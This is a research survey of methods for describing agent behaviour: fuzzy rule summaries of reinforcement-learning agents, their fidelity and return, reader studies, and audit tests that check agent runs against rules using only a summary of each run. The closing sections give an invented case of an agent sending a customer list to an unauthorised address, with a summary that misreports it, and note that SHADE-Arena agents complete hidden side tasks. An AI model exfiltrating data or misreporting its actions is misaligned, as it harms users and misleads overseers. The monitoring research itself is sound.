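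With more than two levels, the words run from "very low" to "very high", and the program codes them as evenly spaced numbers from −1 to 1. It then groups the logged states in which the agent chose a given action by k-means clustering, which puts each state in the cluster with the nearest centre. Within each cluster, it keeps combinations of words, starting with the most frequent, until they make up a set share of the cluster, called the inclusion threshold. A feature enters the description only if it has the same level in all the combinations kept.

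Suppose one cluster contains 100 moments at which the agent pushed right:

| Angle | Speed | Position | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | 50 |
| high | high | high | 25 |
| high | low | low | 25 |

A threshold of 50% keeps only the first row, so the condition is "angle high, speed high and position low". A threshold of 70% also keeps the second row, which reduces the condition to "angle high and speed high". At 100%, the condition is just "angle high". A template joins the conditions from different clusters with "or".

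Raising the threshold from 10% to 100% reduced the share of uncovered states from 14.2% to 0. Mean F1 stayed between 52.7 and 54.4 up to a threshold of 90%, then fell to 42.6 at 100%. Terra and colleagues chose 70%, where mean F1 was highest, and interpreted the drop at 100% as a sign that infrequent states are mostly outliers. The example suggests another explanation, which is that the method cannot state a rule together with its exceptions, so the last 25 moments remove "speed high" from the condition whether or not they are outliers.

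To test the text, the program turns it back into rules. It weights each condition by how often the agent took the rule's action in the logged states that meet the condition. If 200 states meet a condition and the agent pushed right in 150 of them, the condition's weight for "push right" is 0.75. The program adds up the weights of all matching conditions for each action and picks the action with the largest total. Two overlapping conditions with weights of 0.4 for one action can therefore exceed a single condition with a weight of 0.75 for another, so the result depends partly on how the clustering divided the states.

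Some states match no condition. For these, the program uses the action of the condition whose centre is nearest. This fallback is necessary for the rules to control anything, but no reader of the text would carry it out. In LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, an average of 17.2% of the logged states matched no condition in the comparison with the older method, so the fidelity score for this task partly measures the fallback. Separate figures for states that match a condition and states that match none would solve this.

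Two refinements then adjust the limits. The first deals with duplicates, which are conditions that appear under more than one action. It trains a new decision tree on the states that meet a duplicated condition, tries each of the tree's split values in place of the nearest existing limit, and returns the set of limits with the fewest duplicates. The second moves each limit up and down and keeps the position with the highest F1. With six levels, the first refinement reduced the mean number of duplicates from 0.60 to 0.35 without changing F1. The second raised F1 from 75.1 to 76.2, but also raised duplicates to 0.80 and the number of conditions from 21.3 to 22.3.

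### Length against fidelity

The experiments covered three standard test problems and one industrial one. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, it rocks a car with a weak engine back and forth until the car gets up a hill. In LunarLander, it must land softly using four possible engine actions. The industrial task simulates seven mobile-phone base stations serving 10,000 devices, and agents tilt each antenna up or down by one degree or leave it alone. For each task, the researchers logged about 10,000 steps of a trained agent.

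They then varied the number of levels per feature. These are the means over the four tasks:

| Levels | Conditions | Duplicates | Uncovered states | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 2.1% | 74.7% | 59.1 |
| 3 | 15.7 | 1.3 | 4.0% | 78.5% | 70.4 |
| 4 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 5.6% | 76.8% | 69.9 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 0.8 | 5.0% | 80.2% | 75.1 |
| 6 | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5.5% | 79.8% | 75.1 |
| 7 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.7% | 79.4% | 74.3 |

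Adding levels, up to about five, makes the text longer and more faithful. The third level brings most of the gain, adding 11.3 points of F1 with less than one extra condition. Going from three levels to five adds another 4.7 points but also 4.6 conditions, so three levels may well be better for a human reader.

The number of conditions understates how much there is to read, because a single condition can combine several variables. In the published sample, the first condition in the answer to "When will you uptilt?" combines interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and current tilt. The figure printed for it is 19.31%, and more conditions follow.

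MountainCar shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Going from two levels to five raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 91.6%, but it raised mean recall from 62.7% to 91.6%. The agent has three actions, so rules that predict two of them well and almost never predict the third would have a mean recall just under two thirds. The two-level text therefore probably missed a rare action almost completely.

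These scores were computed on the same log that the program used to write the rules, so they may overstate how well the rules would predict new steps. The overstatement is probably small, because about twenty coarse conditions leave little room to overfit 10,000 steps, but only a test on a separate log could confirm that.

In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) converts trained agents into ordered lists of if-then clauses, in which the first clause that applies decides the action. He measured fidelity on states that were not used to write the rules. Dividing each feature into more bins raised fidelity on CartPole above 95%, but the list grew from nine clauses to about 120 over the range of bin numbers he tested. On LunarLander, the list grew from twenty clauses to about 300, and fidelity levelled off near 78%.

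One mathematical reason for this is that conditions with sharp limits on single features can only approximate a slanted boundary by a staircase. Suppose an agent pushes right whenever angle plus speed exceeds 1, with both measured from 0 to 1. On a chart of angle against speed, the boundary between left and right is a diagonal line, but the conditions can only cut the chart horizontally and vertically. Garrido-Merchán proves that for a slanted boundary in d features with B bins each, disagreement shrinks no faster than 1/B, while the number of cells along the boundary grows as B to the power d − 1. Halving the disagreement then takes about 8 times as many cells with CartPole's four features and 128 times as many with LunarLander's eight.

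Fuzzy terms can avoid the staircase because they overlap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides rule-based policies into fuzzy and logic-based ones. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) describes a fuzzy policy in which each rule supports an action to some degree, and the action's total support determines how likely the agent is to choose it. In the example, suppose a value of x counts as "high" to degree x and as "low" to degree 1 − x. Four rules are then enough. High angle and high speed each support pushing right, and low angle and low speed each support pushing left. Right gets more support exactly when angle plus speed exceeds 1, which is the agent's own boundary.

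Terra and colleagues' levels don't overlap. A value just below a limit is fully "low" and one just above it is fully "medium", as with the sharp cut-offs that fuzzy sets were meant to replace. But each state has exactly one combination of words, which makes the counting simple. The fuzzy version's advantage also exists only while a program does the calculation. The sentence "the agent pushes right when the angle is high or the speed is high" leaves out the degrees of membership, so the reader can't reconstruct the diagonal from it.

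### High agreement, low return

In CartPole, the rules written with two levels matched 73.2% of the agent's logged actions on average. Using the rules to control the cart produced 17.4% of the highest return for that task. Guessing between the two actions would match about half the time, so 73.2% is a modest match rate, but the return is still very low.

More agreement does not reliably bring more return either, as these pairs of results from Terra and colleagues show:

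| Task | Rules | Accuracy | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | limits from the median | 72.4% | 20.1% of the highest return |
| CartPole | limits from decision trees | 74.0% | 14.7% of the highest return |
| Antenna tilt | two levels, fewest duplicates | 70.4% | 98% of the agent's reward |
| Antenna tilt | six levels | 78.9% | 90% of the agent's reward |

In MountainCar, increasing the number of levels from two to five raised F1 from 60.9 to 86.9 but shortened the drive up the hill by only about 1%. Adding a sixth level barely changed F1 and lengthened the drive by nearly a fifth. The researchers ran ten episodes per configuration on the standard tasks and had little computing time for the antenna simulation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, the results give no evidence that a tester could infer the return from the fidelity.

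One reason is that some mistakes do more harm than others. In CartPole, pushing the wrong way matters little while the pole is upright but a great deal when it is about to fall. Terra and colleagues blame the failures in CartPole and LunarLander on wrong actions in a few critical states. Garrido-Merchán uses a known identity from reinforcement learning to make this exact. The return lost by replacing the agent with the rules is a sum over the states where the two disagree, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it and by how much better the agent's action would have been there. Plain fidelity weights disagreements only by how often the agent visits those states, so it treats every mistake as equally harmful.

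A tester who knows only the rate of disagreement ε can guarantee only that the loss in return is at most 2Rε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward for a single step and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 1% disagreement, this bound is 200. The returns of any two policies differ by at most 200 under those settings anyway, so a fidelity of 99% guarantees nothing about the return.

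Mistakes also lead to situations that the log doesn't contain. The trained agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so its log has few examples of recovering from a steep lean. One wrong push by the rules soon leads to such a lean, and the rules are based on little data about how to correct it. Garrido-Merchán's LunarLander rules show this effect. As he refined them, they matched the agent's actions in more of the states it had visited, but the lander still crashed at every setting, with returns between −467 and −240.

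His remedy was to run the rules, query the original agent for the action it would take in each state they reached, and write new rules from the enlarged data. This raised the return on LunarLander to 155, against the agent's 221. On CartPole, about 34 clauses were enough for a return of 473, against the agent's 490. The remedy requires access to the agent, since a finished log doesn't show what the agent would do in states it never visited.

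Rules can earn a high return without describing the agent accurately. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, Garrido-Merchán edited the rules and kept every change that raised the return. When the original agent had been trained only briefly, the edited rules outperformed it in all fifteen repetitions but matched its actions only about 71% of the time. They would replace the agent well, but they describe it poorly because they leave out the mistakes an inspector would want to find.

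### Bots that imitate players

Rubio-Manzano and colleagues also used the perception network from the worked case to build a policy. In *Teach me to play, gamer!*, they used it to turn the logs of human players into about 1,160 examples, each consisting of terms such as "distance: small" with their degrees of validity. They trained a decision tree on these examples to predict whether the player would "go ahead" or "get away", and used its predictions to steer a bot in a game similar to Pac-Man.

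The researchers tested the trees by ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the examples, testing on the rest and repeating this until every example has been in a test set:

| Inputs to the tree | How the program labelled the player's action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| protection, distance, closeness to the reward | change in distance to the opponent | 0.910 |
| situation, attitude, movement, time | change in distance to the opponent | 0.876 |
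| all eight perceptions | change in distance to the opponent | 0.890 |
| situation, attitude, movement, time | rules over situation, attitude and movement | 1.000 |
| all eight perceptions | rules over situation, attitude and movement | 1.000 |

The perfect scores in the last two rows are circular. For those tests, a set of rules computed the correct answer from the player's situation, attitude and movement. For example, a wise attitude, a good movement and a safe situation meant "go ahead". The tree received the same three judgements as inputs, so it only had to rediscover the rules. A log of random moves with enough examples of each combination would have given practically the same score. Rubio-Manzano and colleagues recognised this and concluded that the tree had copied the labelling rules rather than the player.

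The results in the first three rows are more informative, because the inputs describe one moment and the label depends on how the distance to the opponent changed. But here too the label is an interpretation of the move. If the distance stayed the same or grew, the move was normally labelled "getting away", even if the player was really trying to reach a reward on the other side of the board. The tree also chooses only between the two labels, and a separate search procedure picks the direction, so an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.91 does not mean that the bot would make the same move as the player nine times out of ten. Cross-validation may also overstate the accuracy. Consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical, so a moment in the test set was easy to classify if the one before or after it was in the training set.

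The tree with all eight perceptions was more accurate than the one with four (0.890 against 0.876), but its bot played less consistently. The bots finished the game faster with each test, taking about two minutes in the first and about a minute and a half in the last. The fastest bots therefore used the trees that had learned nothing about the player beyond the researchers' own rules.

### A surrogate model for unmanned boats

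Replay tests are also possible when the tester cannot read a machine's control software. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues worked with two unmanned boats that survey an area and avoid obstacles. They trained a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a more complicated system, to predict which of six behaviours a boat was showing. Its inputs were five facts about the boat's state, such as its current objective and whether it had found an obstacle. A template then turned each prediction into a sentence.

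On 5,056 examples from ten simulated missions, a decision tree with at most fifteen end points reached 89.8% accuracy. A neural network reached 89.9%, which suggests that the tree's errors were due to the inputs rather than its simplicity. Several errors occurred when the recorded mission progress did not match what the boat was doing. The researchers concluded that the software probably used some internal state that they had not logged.

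They then tested the tree on 1,331 examples from a real trial on the Charles River in Boston, where it scored 99%. This is better evidence than a score on the training data because it comes from separate runs under real conditions. But the trial was easier than the simulations, because the boats never had to hold their position, which the tree sometimes confused with other behaviours.

In one published example of such an error, a boat had already begun its survey, but the generated sentence described it as still on its way to the area. As with the misplaced bot report, readers cannot detect the error from the wording alone. A replay test finds such errors because it compares each prediction with the recorded behaviour.

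### Unseen situations, reasons and readers

A replay test measures agreement only in situations that appear in the log, and the wording of the rules can matter a great deal in other situations. Garrido-Merchán wrote rules for an agent that had to fetch a key and open a door on an 8 × 8 grid, then tested them on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids. Rules about relations, such as "if the agent is facing the key, pick it up", earned almost the same return as the agent on both new grids. Decision trees that used exact positions, such as "the agent's column is at least 5", scored zero on both.

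Fidelity on the original grid poorly predicted how well rules would transfer. The list of relational clauses matched only 91% of the agent's actions there, while decision trees using the same relational terms matched about 99%, yet all of them worked on the new grids. This is a reason to prefer metrics like those used for the game bots, which measure distances between players instead of positions on the board. Relational rules can still fail in new conditions, and nobody can tell from the log alone which ones will.

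Even perfect agreement doesn't show why the agent acted, as in the earlier example of the agent whose energy was low each time an opponent came close. In the boat study, the reasons were uncertain even for the surrogate model. For the mistaken sentence about the survey, the decision tree had used the mission's progress, the current objective and whether the objective had stayed the same, but Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, pointed to the current objective alone. Neither account is evidence about the boat's own software, which had chosen a different behaviour. State diagrams learned from logs can also show that an agent acts differently after an earlier failure, which rules that consider one moment at a time can't express.

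Finally, the program in a replay test uses the text differently from a person. It applies the exact limits of "low", adds up the weights of overlapping conditions and finds the nearest condition when none applies. A person who reads "I do this action when throughput is low" may take it to mean that the agent always does so, although the weight behind the condition may be only 0.6. Terra and colleagues expect readers to assume this, and cite research in which text led people to rely too much on an AI system.

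A program can follow some rules that a reader can't interpret. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, derive decision trees from agents that play Atari games. One tree for Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283. Feature 12 is a number that a neural network computes from the screen image, and it has no name in the game. Qian and Zhao therefore gave human participants game states and the readable policy, and asked them to work out by hand which action the agent would take.

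## Studies with human readers

Qian and Zhao asked participants to work out an agent's next action by hand, which tests whether people can use a description. Many studies are less demanding. Asking readers to rate how clear or helpful a text is measures liking, while asking them to explain what it means measures understanding. In a performance test, readers do a task, such as predicting a move or finding an error, and researchers count how often they succeed. Anyone who wants to inspect agents needs evidence about performance, but the studies closest to behaviour profiles mostly collected ratings.

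### Ratings of clarity and usefulness

In 2017, Rubio-Manzano and Lermanda Senoceaín evaluated their game-playing bots with the similarity score but did not test how well anyone understood the profiles. In 2019, Rubio-Manzano and colleagues also surveyed the students about the quality of teaching and learning with the reports. Even very favourable answers would show only that the students liked the course. To find out whether the profiles helped, a teacher could plant a fault in a bot, give half the students the profile and the other half the raw log, and compare how many in each group find the fault.

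Rubio-Manzano and Trivino's earlier program gave people reports on how they had played a computer game called YADY ("Your actions define you"). The evaluation was positive, but it measured the players' overall experience, which a flattering report might improve as much as an accurate one. Players can also compare a report with their memory of the game, whereas someone inspecting an agent usually hasn't watched the run.

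Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study on the Benefits of using Natural Language*, came closer to measuring understanding. In a web survey about classifying leaves, they tested whether people find a fuzzy system's decision easier to understand when a text interprets the reasoning behind it, and the results supported this. An expert wrote the texts by hand, following guidelines for text-generating programs, so the survey is evidence of what a well-written text can add. A program that fills in templates may not do as well.

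In *Linguistic Summaries as Explanation Mechanism for Classification Problems*, Wrede, Winands and Wilbik used quantified sentences to explain the output of a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes. To explain why the program assigned a flower to a species, they put the flower's measurements into words and stated how many similar flowers belong to that species. One of these sentences was "Almost all flowers with a small petal length are Iris Setosa".

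Nine AI experts, aged 22 to 31, were interviewed about eight such sentences on flowers and glass samples. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings for understandability ranged from 3.77 to 4.55. Usefulness averaged about 3.7 for four of the five examples and 3.11 for the fifth. The group was very small and included only specialists. They didn't have to use the sentences for a task, and the study didn't compare the sentences with a chart or any other kind of explanation.

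The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. Several wanted to know how the researchers had defined the words, because they were not sure they understood them the same way. One participant felt that a summary covering only about half the data was "no better than random". This is wrong for the glass samples, which came in six types, so a random guess would be right only one time in six. Even an AI expert can misjudge a percentage without a comparison, so a behaviour profile should provide one, as in "40% of long runs had many errors, compared with 10% of all runs".

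There is little evidence so far that a formula, such as the number of rules, can replace reader studies as a measure of readability. In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Rosli Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2018) asked 25 practitioners whether simpler designs are easier to interpret, and received diverse answers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) presents a tool that computes several published criteria, along with a user study in which some of those criteria made a significant difference to readers and others mattered less than expected.

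### Predicting an agent's next move

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured performance using a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a medic and an engineer move through a grid of 20 rooms. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic rescues the victims. "Search" agents explore every room before doing anything else, "rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and "fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore both.

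The program explains one action at a time, in three steps:

1. It trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. This happens once per agent.
2. For the action in question, it follows the tree from the top to an end point and keeps the conditions along the way, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
3. It puts these conditions into simple sentences and passes them to a language model, together with a description of the game and three worked examples. The language model then writes the explanation.

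The conditions show which facts the tree used. If the tree checked only for unexplored rooms even though rubble was in view, the agent was probably exploring. The language model is meant to draw such conclusions and put them into ordinary English.

The method is "model-agnostic" because it needs no access to the agent's inner workings. But like Garrido-Merchán's remedy, it needs the agent itself and not just a finished log, because training requires the agent's choices in new situations. The program also gives no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions. For the engineer in search mode, the tree matched 83% of the agent's actions, so about one action in six would go unexplained, and those may well be the unusual actions that an inspector most wants explained.

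Language models sometimes invent facts, so Zhang and colleagues compared the explanations GPT-4 gave when it received the decision path, recorded examples of the agent's behaviour instead, or only the current situation and action. A human expert checked 20 explanations for each type of situation. The results differed most when a search agent and a rescue agent would have made the same move. When the agent was in fact searching, explanations based on the path identified its strategy in 90% of cases. The other two kinds never did, because GPT-4 assumed that an agent on a rescue mission was trying to rescue people. For agents on a fixed route, the figures were 80% with the path, 5% with the examples and 0% with neither.

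Explanations based on the path also contained far less invented content. Giving the model recorded examples sometimes led to more invented content than giving it no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because the model was more cautious without that information. *Generating trustworthy explanations with a language model enriched by fuzzy rule-based systems* also reports significant differences in invented content between its test conditions, in a medical setting where a language model puts the results of fuzzy rules into words.

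In the study, 29 people, mostly students, watched animations of an agent's moves and predicted its next one. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The language model wrote some of the explanations from either the decision path or the recorded examples. A human expert wrote others, and the rest only listed the decision tree's conditions.

Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the example-based ones, the bare list or no explanation. The size of the gain is less certain, because the main text and the appendix assign the same odds ratios to different comparisons:

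| Path-based explanation compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| no explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| explanation based on recorded examples | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| bare list of conditions | 18.1 | 4.0 |

An odds ratio of 14.2 would raise a success rate of 30% to about 86%. The main text and appendix also differ on whether weak explanations do harm. The main text's figures imply that people predicted considerably worse after reading an example-based explanation than after reading none, while the appendix's figures imply little difference. The appendix is probably right, because the ratio of 14.2 has the smallest standard error. That is expected for the comparison with no explanation, since that condition had about four times as many answers as the others.

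The test was also fairly easy for a good explanation to pass. Participants were told to predict the next action from the explanation, and an explanation such as "the engineer is heading east to clear the rubble in room (2, 2)" practically contains the answer. The result shows that the path-based texts usually pointed to the right goal and people could use them to predict the next action. It does not show whether readers could predict what the agent would do in a situation that came without an explanation, which someone deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know.

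Zhang and colleagues also asked participants which of two explanations they found more helpful. The answers did not match the predictions:

| Alternative to the path-based explanation | Predictions with the alternative | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| explanation based on recorded examples | worse | no significant difference |
| bare list of conditions | worse | participants preferred the path-based text |
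| human expert's explanation | no significant difference | participants preferred the expert's text |

In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an example-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy, but still rated it as equal or better because it could have been true of some other agent. This is a strong reason to distrust studies that collect only ratings. The apparent tie between the path-based and expert explanations is weaker evidence, because it rests on 16 pairs of answers in which only one of the two explanations led to a correct prediction.

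Participants also marked any statements they believed to be false. Their marks were not significantly associated with the statements that were actually invented, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably detect inventions. The data are too limited for such a firm conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.62, but its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.26 to 10, which includes both poor and quite good detection. The researchers' advice that designers should prevent inventions at the source is still sound, because the study provides no evidence that readers will catch them.

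### Accepting wrong answers

In *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, Fernández, Gámez and colleagues came closest to testing fault-finding. They trained a fuzzy decision tree to recognise eight styles of beer from colour, bitterness and strength, and asked 26 researchers in fuzzy systems to judge whether its answers were right. Everyone saw a diagram of the tree with the active branches highlighted, the beer's measurements and a short description of each style.

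Half the participants also read a plain explanation, for example that a beer is a stout because it is brown or black and has session or standard strength ("session" is the weakest level). The other half read a longer version with a note on which of these features are usual for a stout and which, such as session strength, are unusual.

Each participant judged one answer of each kind. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

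| The tree's answer | Explanation | Accepted it | Unsure | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, high confidence | plain | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| | with context | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| right, low confidence | plain | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| wrong, high confidence | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| | with context | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| wrong, low confidence | plain | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| | with context | 8 | 2 | 3 |

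Fernández and colleagues found that readers of the longer version, which adds context, rejected 5 of 26 wrong answers, compared with 2 of 26 for the plain version. They concluded that the added context helps people detect errors, but with so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. The longer version also took more time.

More worryingly, both groups often accepted wrong answers. Together they accepted 32 of 52 (62%) and rejected only 7. They accepted right answers given with low confidence slightly less often, in 15 of 26 cases (58%). Apart from the easiest cases, the participants hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although they were experts in this kind of system and had the tree in front of them. Even so, 17 of the 26 participants agreed that the information was useful for the task.

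This looks like over-reliance, which Terra and colleagues also feared for their descriptions of agents, but the study can't show that the text caused it. No group worked from the diagram alone, and the participants may simply have known little about beer. Still, the text could plausibly have misled them, because an explanation of a wrong answer gives the program's reasons for that answer and so normally fits it well. Only information from outside the explanation can reveal the mistake. The sentence about unusual features provides some, because it compares the beer with others. In a behaviour profile, a sentence such as "unlike most runs of this agent, this run changed file permissions" could do the same, provided the designer has included permissions among the metrics.

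### What readers take "many" and "most" to mean

The experts who asked Wrede and colleagues for definitions had good reason to do so. In *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*, Alonso and Mencar argue that readers can understand a program's description only if the formal definitions of its words closely match the meanings they already have in mind. They call this match "semantic co-intension", and using fuzzy sets does not guarantee it.

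Even the designers of these systems disagree about what "most" means. Under Kacprzyk's definition, "most" is fully true once the share reaches 80%, but in the study by Wrede and colleagues its truth is still 0 at 80% and rises to 1 at 85%. The bot reports use "several" and "many" instead.

| Share | Truth of "most", Kacprzyk | Truth of "most", Wrede | Word in the bot reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.30 | 0 | several |
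| 65% | 0.70 | 0 | several |
| 71% | 0.82 | 0 | many |
| 83% | 1 | 0.60 | many |

Anna Wilbik co-wrote papers that used each of the two definitions of "most". Phrases that sound exact can be as unreliable as "most". Under the definitions in the interview study, "at least half" has a truth value of 0 at exactly 50%, but "at least three quarters" has a truth value of 0.4 at 72%.

Ordinary readers also vary in how they interpret vague words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assigns fixed probabilities to phrases in its reports, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90%. In an experiment across 24 countries, people typically interpreted these phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase moved their estimates closer to the official meaning. Words for amounts, such as "many" and "few", lack a natural boundary just as "likely"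 does.

No single threshold can therefore suit every reader. Moving the start of "many" from 67% to 60% would help some people and mislead others. The simplest fix is to print the share beside the word, which would also have made the misplaced bot report easier to spot. Where there is no share, the summary can print the definition instead, as in "the opponent was close (within four squares)". Readers who understand the word differently can then go by the share or the definition.

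The choice of number matters. In the interviews about glass samples, participants saw two sentences that began with "many", one with a validity (degree of truth) of 0.27 and one with a validity of 0.79. All nine preferred the second, mainly because of its higher validity. In that study, the validity of "many" rises from 0 at a share of 60% to 1 at 65%, so the two sentences described shares of about 61% and 64%. Participants saw this difference of less than three percentage points as the difference between a weak statement and a strong one.

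The same thing happened with a pair of sentences about irises. "Almost all flowers with long petal width are Iris Virginica" had a validity of 0.73, and the version with "most" had a validity of 1. Both describe the same share of flowers, about 94%. Six of the nine participants chose "most", although "almost all" gives a better idea of the share. Several seem to have understood validity as the chance that a sentence is correct, rather than its degree of truth. One found less than full validity reassuring, because "nothing ever in life is 100% sure". A program should therefore print the share, which people can interpret without fuzzy logic, and use validity only to select sentences.

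Wrede, Winands and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Explainable Linguistic Summaries*, suggest adapting the text to each reader instead. A program could store personal definitions of the words, or learn which sentences a person wants by asking them to accept or reject examples. Each answer would remove about half of the remaining candidates, so ten answers would reduce a thousand sentences to one. They have not yet tested this on readers.

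Both ideas have drawbacks for inspecting agents. If "many" starts at 50% for one inspector and at 80% for another, they can receive different reports on the same run and will have trouble comparing their findings. Learning from accepted and rejected sentences is riskier, because it selects for what people like to read, and the participants in the search-and-rescue study liked explanations that didn't help them. Wrede and colleagues also propose a less risky option, which is to let readers ask the program to "tell me more". It would then show how the truth of a sentence changes with a stronger quantifier or an extra condition. A reader who doubts a sentence could examine it this way without changing what anyone else sees.

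### Text against graphs

If a report has to include numbers anyway, a graph might work better than sentences. The best-known experiments comparing the two took place in neonatal intensive care, where nurses and doctors interpret continuous recordings of a baby's heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure. In an early experiment, staff chose appropriate actions more often after reading summaries written by human experts than after looking at graphs of the same data, yet they preferred the graphs. Researchers on the BabyTalk project later also tested computer-generated summaries. Staff made about equally good decisions with these as with the graphs, and better ones with the human-written summaries.

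These experiments measured decisions by people who do the job, so they are better evidence than any of the rating studies. They support using text, but the advantage depended on human writers, who choose what matters and connect events into a story. A behaviour profile made of six separate template sentences lacks both that selection and a connecting story. People's preferences again did not match their performance.

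Wrede and colleagues also argue for text by citing an OECD skills survey in which many adults had trouble with numbers and advanced graphs. This difficulty matters more for reports to the public, such as the household energy advice that Alonso and Mencar describe, than for engineers who inspect agents and read graphs every day.

A summary can combine text with graphs, as the energy reports and the bots' behaviour profiles do. For a run log, a timeline could show that all the dangerous moments came in the first minute, which the sentence "several situations were dangerous" leaves out. The sentence, in turn, explains what the timeline measures. The beer study shows that people can still miss mistakes when they have both.

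### Showing selected scenes

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, propose a different kind of summary that shows users how an agent behaves in a few carefully chosen situations. It is meant to help people before they rely on an agent, for instance when choosing between two agents or deciding how much freedom to give one. In medicine, such a summary would present several patients in different conditions with the treatment the agent would choose for each, whereas an explanation of a single decision might give the reasons for prescribing a drug to one patient.

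Amir and colleagues divide the work of summarising an agent's behaviour into selecting situations, presenting them in terms that people understand, and building an interface for exploring further. A good selection covers the situations that matter to the user, is short enough to review, and indicates how likely each situation is. Systems that answer questions about an agent, such as Hayes and Shah's, rely on users to think of the right questions. Amir and colleagues point out that this takes effort and does not ensure that users understand the overall strategy. Their position paper argues for the proposal but does not test it in an experiment.

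Scenes keep much of what template sentences lose. A ten-second replay shows the order of events and the direction an opponent came from, and viewers can judge whether the situation was dangerous. But viewers have to generalise from a few cases, and the scenes alone don't show how common each kind of behaviour is. The selection can also leave out as much as a template does. If an agent makes a thousand careful edits and deletes one branch, five scenes picked at random will include the deletion only about once in 200 tries. A program that looks for important scenes needs a person to define "important", just as a template needs a person to define "dangerous".

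The search-and-rescue study provides some evidence about how well scenes work without text. Participants watched an animation of the agent's moves before each prediction, and they predicted significantly better once they had also read a path-based explanation. However, nobody had chosen the scenes to reveal the agent's strategy, and scenes chosen that way might have led to better predictions.

Written summaries and scenes can also support each other, because a fuzzy description already contains the information needed to choose examples. For "many situations (92%) were dangerous", a program could link to the moment that fits "dangerous" best, one that barely fits and one that does not fit at all. Readers would see what the designer means by "dangerous" and could object if the supposedly dangerous moment looks harmless to them. To test this, researchers could plant faults in an agent and compare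 how many people find them with the text, the scenes or both.

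## Audit tests: finding rule violations from a summary alone

In an audit test, the tester gives a reader a rule and a summary of a run, but not the run log, and asks whether the agent broke the rule. A separate check of the full log supplies the right answer. The studies with human readers did not plant faults in an agent and count how many of them people found, and audit tests are the closest to that experiment. In the largest audit test described here, the reader is a language model. A good result therefore shows that the summary contains the evidence and that the model can find it, but people might do better or worse with the same text.

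### Logs made of text

Unlike a game log, the log of a language-model agent is mostly text, such as messages, tool calls and file changes. It contains few numbers apart from times and counts, which are rarely enough to tell whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. This gives fuzzy templates little usable data, so developers usually have a second language model write the summary.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to email the March invoice to a customer named Dana. Entry 212 of the log records one email to Dana, with the file all_customers.csv attached and a copy sent to p.hale@mailbox.example, an address the user never mentioned.

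A designer who expected questions about email volume might have written a template that prints "the agent sent few emails (1)". Anyone with the log and the definition of "few" can recompute that sentence. But the report will mention the copy only if the designer thought to compare recipients with the addresses in the user's messages.

A language model might write, "The agent sent Dana the full customer list and copied in an address the user had not mentioned", without being told to look for either problem. For the same run, it might instead write, "The agent emailed Dana the March invoice, as the user had approved". This second summary leaves out the copied address, names the wrong attachment and includes an approval that was never given. The two summaries are equally fluent, and neither is based on definitions that a reader could use to recompute it.

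### A record written before the rules exist

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested whether a model's summary can replace the log when the rules come later. After an incident, for instance, a company may want to know which of its stored runs emailed an address the user never mentioned. Their method has three steps:

1. A writer model reads each log once, without seeing any rules, and writes a record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. Its instructions tell it to leave out judgements.
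2. When a new rule (a "policy") arrives, a reader model receives the rule and the record, but not the log.
3. The reader returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

The writer and the reader are both Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, a fairly small model. The researchers compared a structured record with a narrative one. The structured record has seven fixed sections, including a list of completed actions, a count of operations and the user's explicit limits. The narrative record is a detailed chronological account with a target length of about 1,100 tokens.

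The audit tests used 900 logs, 300 from each of three benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents do office tasks such as managing email and travel, and in half of the SHADE-Arena logs the agent also completed a hidden side task. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The remaining logs come from the telephone-company part of its successor, τ²-bench.

The rules came in several types. "Atomic" rules forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase. "Paraphrased" rules forbid the same actions without naming the tools involved. "Compositional" rules combine several facts, such as the total of all payments. Scripts checked the tool results to determine which runs had broken which rules.

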